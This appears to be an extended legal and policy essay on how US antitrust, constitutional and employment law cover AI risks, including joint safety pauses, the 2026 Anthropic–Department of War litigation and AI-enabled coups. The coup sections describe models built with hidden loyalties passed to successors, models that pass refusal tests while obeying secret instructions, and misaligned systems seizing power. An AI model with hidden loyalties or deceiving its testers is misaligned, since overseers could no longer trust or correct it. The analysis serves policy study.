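Competition law partly covers the exclusion of rivals. Its coverage is strongest for mergers between large competitors that the agencies learn about in advance. Monopoly cases can also succeed, but the remedy may arrive after the market has changed, and judges hesitate to break companies up. In 2026 a second federal judge, in Virginia, ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but rejected a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Competition law covers the takeover only nominally. Growth through better products is not an offense, however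 much power it brings, and the authorities have so far also let partnerships that don't confer control go ahead. These are gaps unless constitutional or other law fills them. How far a president may direct the agencies is a constitutional question.

A more competitive market would not necessarily spread political power. Guggenberger counts five people who effectively control the development of frontier AI, at companies that compete fiercely with one another. If those companies had equal market shares, no competition agency would have a reason to intervene, but all five people would still have more influence over the technology than most legislators. A head of state who wanted AI systems for an illegal purpose would need only one willing supplier, and might find one more easily among five companies than in a market with only one. However, five companies are harder to capture than one, and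 each has a reason to expose what its competitors are doing.

Competition can also make the listed risks worse. A company a year ahead of its rivals can spend three months testing a model, while one a week ahead may lose its customers if it does. Uber's engineers switched off their car's emergency brake under this kind of pressure. If a judge split the leading developer into three, each part might face the same pressure. A dominant developer has more time for testing but no rival to push it to use that time well, so it isn't clear that protecting its lead would make the public safer. Competing developers could agree to slow down, but competition law may treat that agreement as illegal.

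## When competition law stands in the way of joint safety limits

Competition law also restricts rivals who agree to slow down for safety. Suppose five developers agree not to train a model above a certain size until they can test it for dangerous biological knowledge. The agreement might make everyone safer, but it is also a deal between competitors to stop improving their products.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it doesn't apply to a developer that slows down alone. In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But rivals may overtake a company that pauses alone. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026),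 in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against agreeing with rivals to slow down or pause.

### How judges treat agreements between rivals

American judges use two main approaches. Under the *per se rule*, they condemn certain kinds of agreement without asking whether the agreement had a good purpose. These include deals between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Under the *rule of reason*, they weigh the harm an agreement does to competition against its benefits, and defendants usually win.

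A joint limit on training looks a lot like a limit on output. The Supreme Court has sometimes been more lenient toward such limits, as in a 1984 case about college football broadcasts, where it reasoned that sports teams can't play without agreeing on some rules. That reasoning may not extend to AI developers, who can build models without one another's help.

The most difficult case for safety agreements is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred members from discussing fees with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, and called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that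 competition is good for the country, and that judges could not reopen the question for individual industries, even where safety was at stake.

Even if a safety agreement escapes the per se rule, the only benefits that count under the rule of reason are benefits to competition, such as better products or more choice, so preventing deaths is not enough by itself. Developers could argue that a common safety test helps customers compare models, but it is hard to make that argument for a promise not to build better ones.

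Felstead thinks a judge might treat joint limits on AI more leniently because its worst risks fall on people who never bought the product. That distinction is weaker than it seems, since most people who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either. The possible scale of the harm is a stronger distinction, but developers can't be sure that a judge would accept it.

The Court's suspicion also has some historical basis. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of agreeing not to compete over devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as joint research, and they settled without a trial. An agreement to go slowly can make the public less safe, and companies may describe it in much the same way as one that makes people safer.

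### Four kinds of safety agreement

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation that range from joint testing to a pause in development. The table covers the four that matter most here. Its middle column is a forecast, because no court has ruled on any of them for frontier AI.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What raises the risk |
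|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason, low risk | Talk of prices, release dates or training plans |
| Common safety tests | Rule of reason, low to moderate risk | Tests that favor their authors, or a promise not to release models that fail |
| Shared outside evaluators | Usually no agreement between rivals; otherwise probably rule of reason | One company's failed test obliges the others to stop |
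| A joint limit on training or release | Serious risk of per se condemnation | Binding promises with penalties for breaking them |

Developers can warn one another about a new way to get weapons advice out of a model without disclosing their business plans. The antitrust risk rises if the companies in a group keep something valuable from everyone else. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives a group of companies exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to find security flaws. The article cites an analysis arguing that the arrangement might breach Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

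**Common tests.** A company that helps write a safety standard can use it against competitors. In 1971 an official of a leading maker of boiler safety devices helped draft an engineering society's letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. Developers that write tests for frontier models could similarly use those tests against a small company whose model works differently.

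The law firm Holland & Knight notes that Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators does not require competitors to coordinate, since each company can hire an evaluator by itself. But companies that sign separate contracts can still have an illegal agreement with each other. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us got several toy makers to restrict sales to discount clubs, each on the understanding that the others would too. A federal appeals court treated this as an agreement among the toy makers.

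Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out the most detailed plan for a coordinated pause, according to Felstead. Under their plan, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small. A formal agreement could be illegal per se. A version in which every developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

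Binding commitments, inspections and penalties would make companies more likely to keep to a pause, but they would also give an antitrust plaintiff proof that an agreement exists.

Customers and state attorneys general can sue, as well as federal officials. Customers can seek three times their losses, so a pause that cost them $2 billion could cost the developers $6 billion. State attorneys general don't have to follow the Justice Department's lead. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), a group of states continued a case against the ticket company Live Nation after the department had settled, and won a jury verdict.

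### The protection that already exists

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks, such as malware signatures, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis published on Mondaq, the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of AI development, the capabilities of models or their release dates.

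The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Congress has let the act lapse and then revived it for short periods, so companies should check that it is in force. The exemption does not cover information about biological weapons unless a cyber threat is also involved.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Judges must apply the rule of reason to ventures that qualify, and companies that notify the government in advance owe only actual damages, not triple, if they lose an antitrust suit. Developers could use the act to build safety tests together. But its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, and a joint limit on training is such an agreement. A 2004 amendment protects organizations that write standards but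 not the companies that take part. That could matter soon, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are reportedly working on an industry standards body (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*).

Companies also used to have general guidance in the federal *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), which set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. One covered collaborators with no more than 20% of the market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts remained outside it. In a market of five equal developers, at most two could have used the research zone together. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se.

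The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked the public for ideas on new ones in February 2026. They had issued no replacement by July, according to AI Central. In September, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Anyone planning a collaboration should check for newer guidance. Even generous guidance would only describe what federal agencies intend to do. Judges might find it persuasive, but states and customers could still sue.

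### The waiver dispute of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on September 12 that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. One of the three steps he proposed was for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits. According to Holland & Knight, these could include limits on the computing power used for training and on the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support, and asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

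The request was ambiguous, because a conversation about safety needs much less protection than a joint limit on training. Many of his critics answered the request about conversations:

- **September 13.** Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan another attempt by Silicon Valley's leading companies to shape the rules. He objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing them behind an antitrust waiver.
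- **September 14.** Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products and that AI had no exemption from them.
- **September 15.** Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.
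- **September 15.** OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.
- **September 17.** Woodward offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and said that nobody had asked for one.
- **September 19.** Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department's antitrust chief under Biden, said that legitimate work on safety needed no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

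Officials from both parties thus agreed that developers can cooperate on safety without a waiver, which is probably right for threat information and most joint testing. But none of these replies shows that a binding joint limit would be lawful. According to Mondaq's analysis, Kanter was distinguishing between sharing threats and behaving like a cartel. By October 7, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The officials who thought a waiver unnecessary had less reason to think that existing law was enough for a coordinated slowdown.

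Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed something narrower, a carveout that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, said the carveout had become part of the annual defense bill. Gold (2026) wrote on September 17, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, before later negotiations, so it may not have survived. Congress was still negotiating the bill on December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if the final text includes the carveout, it would protect information sharing, which is the activity that least needed protection.

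### What a waiver would need

Opponents fear that the largest companies would use a waiver to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning. Google's stake in Anthropic makes the problem worse, because it already gives two of the three companies in the safety talks less reason than usual to compete.

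The form of the limit decides much of this. Suppose the largest training runs of three developers use 100, 50 and 10 units of computing power:

- If everyone stops, the order stays as it is.
- If each may double its largest run every year, the figures become 200, 100 and 20. The smallest company is still at a tenth of the leader's size, and the gap between them has grown from 90 units to 180.
- If nobody may go above 100, the smaller companies can catch up.

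A common ceiling is therefore the best choice for competition, but more companies would reach the most dangerous level under it, and the leading company would have the most reason to refuse it.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the existing law closest to a workable waiver. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings, and the agreement expires unless they renew it. The government used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate the supply of medical goods.

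A waiver for AI should keep those safeguards. It should also cover only named risks and exclude prices, customers and hiring. Smaller developers, including those that publish their models, should be able to join on equal terms and help write the tests. The companies should not choose the people who decide when a pause starts and ends. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article hostile to his plan, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm paid that much by one developer shouldn't decide when that developer's competitors may train.

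An agency statement or a voluntary accord, like the one six companies signed at the White House in September, would not be enough, because only Congress can bind private plaintiffs and the states. Congress should also set the criteria for a waiver itself, because a waiver that the president can grant or refuse at will gives him power over the companies. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into four carmakers that had agreed with California on stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the inquiry a few months later without bringing a case.

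A US waiver would not bind competition authorities in other countries. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to make developers stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Rivals can also lobby together for such a law without breaching antitrust law, even for selfish reasons. In his September essay, Amodei already preferred regulation covering every US frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate, and his November principles include a legal limit on self-improvement. A mandatory limit would remove most of the antitrust problem, but it could still protect the leading companies if it held each company at its current level instead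 of setting a common ceiling.

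## Whether constitutional checks cover a seizure or slow capture of power

Competition law mostly stops at the edge of the market, so anyone who thinks that existing law covers a takeover of the government has to rely on the constitution. The people who wrote the US Constitution did worry about tyrants and standing armies. How well it works when AI is involved depends on who is gaining power and how:

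- A government uses AI against its own citizens, for example by watching all of them at once.
- A leader replaces the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order with AI systems that won't.
- The leaders of a company gain control of a state, as Apex's executives did.

### Why coups need people

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Protesters got in the soldiers' way, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and within about three hours 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. Four months later the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. The constitution gave the Assembly the right to end martial law, but the judges noted that the vote was possible partly because soldiers and police had done their duties half-heartedly.

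Even dictators depend on soldiers to supply force and on civil servants to run the government. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence in three ways.

The head of an institution could create an AI workforce that is loyal only to him. A president, for example, might automate parts of the army and the civil service for ordinary reasons of cost and speed, then insist that the systems obey him personally.

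A developer could also build hidden loyalties into a model. An army that bought the model would see a normal product. If the model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalties on to them. People who hold no public office could use this method to prepare a coup inside an institution they don't run.

Finally, a few people in a company or a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves. With superhuman help in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, they could increase their power until they were able to stage a coup.

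An illegal plan is more likely to be refused or exposed if it needs many officials. If it needs 100, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that nobody does is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI systems that always obey replace 95 of them, that chance rises to 0.98^5, or about 90%. The 13% is unreliable because real officials don't decide independently. One public refusal encourages others, and a careful plotter picks loyal people. But neither effect would help stop the plan if almost nobody were left to refuse.

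A seizure of power can also be slow. In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson distinguishes a military coup from two other threats: a private group building its own AI-controlled armed forces, and an elected leader using AI to dismantle checks and balances.

The argument has weak points. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offense, and it assumes that institutions would hand over critical work without serious safeguards. If several rival groups had equally good systems, none would have a decisive advantage. But the danger remains even if the AI is hard to control. A commenter under an online post of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter would have to trust his AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep them in check, which would make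 it easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. In that case, a risk that safety laws leave out would lead directly to loss of control, which they do list.

### Surveillance and bought data

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Agencies argue that the ruling does not stop them from buying similar records from a data broker, because anyone can buy them. A report to the Director of National Intelligence, made public in 2023, confirmed that intelligence agencies buy large amounts of such data, including data about Americans. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

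The Fourth Amendment mainly governs how the government obtains information, and puts few limits on how it analyzes records it already has. That mattered less when people had to read the records. If an analyst needs an hour to profile one person, profiling 300 million people would take 150,000 analysts working full-time for a year. An AI system could do the same job for the price of the computing, without involving analysts who might blow the whistle.

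People also struggle to bring a case because federal courts require *standing*, which means that plaintiffs must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was intercepting their calls with people abroad. They lost 5–4 because they couldn't prove it. A few months later, Edward Snowden leaked a secret order showing that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a different law. An appeals court ruled that program illegal in 2015. The plaintiffs could bring that case because the leak proved that the agency had their records.

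A criminal defendant can ask the judge to exclude illegally obtained evidence. That doesn't help people whom an agency watches but never prosecutes. And because SB 53 leaves out risks from lawful federal activity, it doesn't require a developer to assess what the agency does with its model.

### Orders, soldiers and money

Separation of powers means a president needs other people's agreement for most things. Congress makes the laws and controls the money, and the Constitution forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. He gave them back, although the judges had no means of making him do so.

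Limits on using the military at home come mostly from statutes. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit continued, because the government had not identified a law that would let the military enforce the law there. The Insurrection Act is a broad exception, and judges have traditionally let the president decide whether an emergency justifies using it. The Posse Comitatus Act also doesn't cover civilian agencies, so a president could give the drones to an immigration or police agency instead.

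These rules govern what the military does, but none of them prevents a president from changing which people or machines do it. Soldiers have a duty to disobey a plainly illegal order and can be court-martialed for following one, but neither the duty nor the punishment applies to an AI system. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but a defense secretary can rewrite it.

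Criminal liability is a weak check on presidents. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. The House can still impeach a president and the Senate can remove him by a two-thirds vote, but this ends his hold on power only if the people and machines with the weapons comply with the decision.

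### When a company holds the power

Under the *state action doctrine*, most constitutional rights bind governments and not private companies. A company counts as the government only in a few situations, such as when officials compel its action or act jointly with it, or when it performs a function that traditionally only governments have performed. In 1946 the Supreme Court held that a company that owned a whole town in Alabama could not have a woman arrested for handing out religious leaflets there. But in 1974 it held that a private electricity company did not need to give a customer a hearing before cutting off her power, even though the company was heavily regulated and probably had a monopoly.

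A developer that ran elections might therefore have to respect the Constitution, but one whose models only advised election officials probably would not, however much the officials relied on the advice. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that algorithmic systems now allocate benefits and process immigration claims with "no clear line of constitutional accountability". They want constitutional review of any system that performs a public function. This would change the law, and it would apply more easily to the Apex models than to the Apex executives.

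Criminal law does bar company leaders from bribery and from seditious conspiracy, which requires a plan to use force. But a chief executive could gain control through good advice, campaign money and officials' dependence on his products without committing either crime. The First Amendment protects much of this conduct, because lobbying and political spending are forms of speech.

### The German contrast

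Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, deals better with some of these problems. Its first article requires all public authorities to respect human dignity, and anyone can bring a complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court after using up other remedies.

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws that let the police in Hesse and Hamburg analyze stored data automatically. Hesse's police used software from the US company Palantir. The complainants did not have to prove that the police had analyzed their data. The judges treated the analysis as an intrusion separate from the collection, because it can produce new knowledge about a person. They struck down Hamburg's law and restricted the use of Hesse's until its legislature replaced it. American law is weakest on the same two points, who has standing to sue and whether analysis counts as a separate intrusion.

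German judges also apply constitutional rights indirectly to private disputes. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court held that football stadium operators could not ban a fan without an objective reason, because they had opened their events to the public and a ban shut him out of a significant part of social life. A dominant AI company in Germany might face similar limits on how it treats customers, but those limits probably would not stop its owner from gaining influence over ministers.

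Since 1968 the Basic Law has also given all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. The right is most useful to soldiers and officials, who can stop a coup by refusing to take part. If AI does their work, the right remains but fewer people are in a position to use it.

### Which enforcers the president can fire

For 90 years, Congress could limit the president's power to fire the heads of some US agencies. Under a 1935 Supreme Court precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered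 independent* (2026).

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, overruling a 1935 precedent. The law firm Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that Congress can no longer protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from being fired at will. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president may now fire the heads of many other "independent" agencies at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. In a separate case, the justices did not let Trump fire one of its officials, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

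The FTC, which enforces competition law and is investigating AI companies, now answers to the president as the Justice Department does. A new federal AI regulator would too, even if Congress designed it as an independent commission. A legislator who wants an enforcer that a president can't fire has to rely on federal judges, private plaintiffs or the states, most of which elect their attorneys general.

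Boards that oversee surveillance have the same weakness. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, leaving it with too few members to act.

According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*, the majority relied on the First Congress, where James Madison and others held that a president may remove executive officers at will. Another argument for the ruling is that voters can hold a president responsible for an agency only if he controls it. His control could also help against capture by a company, because he could fire a commissioner the company had won over. But that control makes things worse when the president is the one gaining power, or when the company has already won him over.

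### Anthropic against the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) tested whether a developer's contract and the courts can limit what a government does with AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to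 address.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On March 3, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

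| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Early ruling | Temporarily blocked the government's measures in March | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
| Final ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |

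Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which involves an adversary's sabotage or subversion. The government first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, then backed away from the claim. Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) point out in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that her order leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

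The appeals court in Washington decided that the other statute does not require bad intent. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarizes the reasoning. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the government said that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate in combat. It also rejected the constitutional claims. (In the California case, the record showed that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation.)

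On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the government "only had to win once", according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

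The contract was a weak check even before the department attacked it. According to the district court's order, the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used its model, so it might never have known if officials had broken the terms. One supplier's refusal also works only if the others refuse too, or if its product is much better than theirs. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

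Lin upheld a company's right to criticize the government, which is narrower than protecting citizens' privacy. No judge decided whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal, and nobody it might have affected was a party. Anthropic spent most of the year under at least one designation, despite having money, lawyers and public attention.

Defenders of the government see the danger of concentrated power in the company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to a crucial supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. The argument is serious, because a company that can switch off an army's AI has power that no voter gave it. But Anthropic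 could not switch anything off, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. Seventeen former national security officials warned of the opposite danger, arguing in a court filing that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

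### Statutes, an amendment or an AI that refuses

Congress could close several of the gaps by statute. It could require agencies to get a warrant before buying data that they would need a warrant to demand, limit automated analysis as the German court did, and let people challenge a program without proving that it targeted them, as far as the constitutional rules on standing allow. It could also require a human official to approve arrests and any use of force against civilians. Davidson and his colleagues propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single hidden loyalty could affect all of those systems, and that AI projects audit their models for such loyalties.

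A president can veto these laws, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Officials can also interpret a statute in secret, as they did when they relied on a law about business records for the phone records program that Snowden exposed.

A constitutional amendment would be harder to get around. A president can't veto one, and it could bind companies directly, as the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery does. But it needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. The most recent amendment took effect in 1992, more than 200 years after Congress proposed it. An amendment would also have to be general enough to still apply as the technology changes, so judges would have to decide what it meant. It would help most against slow capture, while officials still care whether they are breaking the law.

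The most novel remedy is to build AI that refuses illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. The alternative, they argue, is AI "henchmen" that obey their bosses without a human subordinate's moral scruples or fear of prison. They consider law-following most important for agents that exercise government power. If it worked, AI soldiers would restore the check that human soldiers provide, perhaps more reliably, since they would not fear losing their jobs or pensions.

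One objection to having AI systems refuse illegal orders is that lawyers disagree about what the law requires. If a system follows the government's legal advice, the leader can appoint lawyers who will approve his plan. If it follows its own reading, its developer gains influence over the state. A workable compromise would be for the system to refuse only plainly illegal orders, the standard that already applies to soldiers, and refer doubtful ones to a court or another official.

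Making AI models follow the law also does not prevent harmful uses that are legal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. If it is legal to buy and analyze the whole country's location data, a law-abiding model will do it. A leader who controls the legislature could also change the law before using the model.

Someone also has to check that the model really follows the law. A developer could train a model to refuse illegal orders in every test and still obey a secret instruction, and a government with a copy of the model could retrain it to stop refusing. A system that refuses wrongly in battle could get people killed, a fear the Washington judges thought reasonable. Under their ruling, a government could treat a model's refusals as grounds for excluding its maker, so Congress would probably have to require law-following in the AI that agencies buy before a developer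 could safely offer it to them. A model that only refuses is also much less dangerous than one that tries to stop a coup itself, because an AI that acts against its operators whenever it judges that they are breaking the law would be hard to tell apart from one that has escaped control.

### Applying the coverage test

| Question | Surveillance by a government | A leader who replaces people with AI | Company leaders who gain control of a state |
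|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Partly: searches, but rarely bought data or analysis | Partly: illegal orders, but not replacing the people who might refuse them | Partly: bribery and force, but not influence |
| Actor | Yes | Yes, though immunity protects a president from many prosecutions | Criminal law yes, most constitutional rights no |
| Authority | Weak: judges and Congress rarely learn of secret programs | Good while Congress still controls the money | Weak: nobody has a duty to look inside the company |
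| Case | Hard without proof of being a target | Hard until he uses the systems against someone | Prosecutors only, in most cases |
| Timing | Fair, since a court can stop a program later | Poor once the systems are in place | Poor |
| Remedy | Good for known programs | Depends on people who will enforce it | Poor: a conviction doesn't end a government's dependence |
| Independence | Courts yes, federal agencies no | Courts yes, but they rely on the executive to obey | Doubtful once he influences the president |

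US law partly covers surveillance. It covers physical searches, demands for sensitive records, and illegal programs that become public, but has gaps for buying data, analyzing data that agencies already hold, and programs that stay secret.

Constitutional checks weaken as a leader replaces people with AI. At first, Congress can refuse funding, judges can forbid a deployment, and officers can decline to take part, as Korean soldiers in effect did. By the end, the same laws cover the risk in name only, because they work only if someone carries out judgments against the person who controls the force. A defender of existing law can therefore meet the burden of proof only for an attempt that still needs many people. For later attempts, the question is whether Congress can find out how far the replacement has gone, and no law currently requires anyone to tell it.

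Constitutional checks only nominally cover the slow capture of a state by company leaders, except where the leaders bribe officials, use force or take over a public function. The evidence that would reveal such a plan early is inside the company, and constitutional law gives no one a right to look for it there.

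## Whether employment, tax and welfare law cover job loss

Competition law, constitutions and treaties offer little to a clerk who loses a job to software, so whether the law covers such losses depends mainly on employment, tax and welfare law. Those laws mostly take effect when an employer dismisses someone. But the evidence so far suggests that if AI is already reducing employment, it does so mainly by leading employers to hire fewer young people.

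### What the 2026 evidence can show

The most detailed American figures come from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose about 6% overall and about 4% even in the most exposed group.

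Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Young people in exposed occupations did not lose or leave their jobs more often than before, so the gap comes from reduced hiring.

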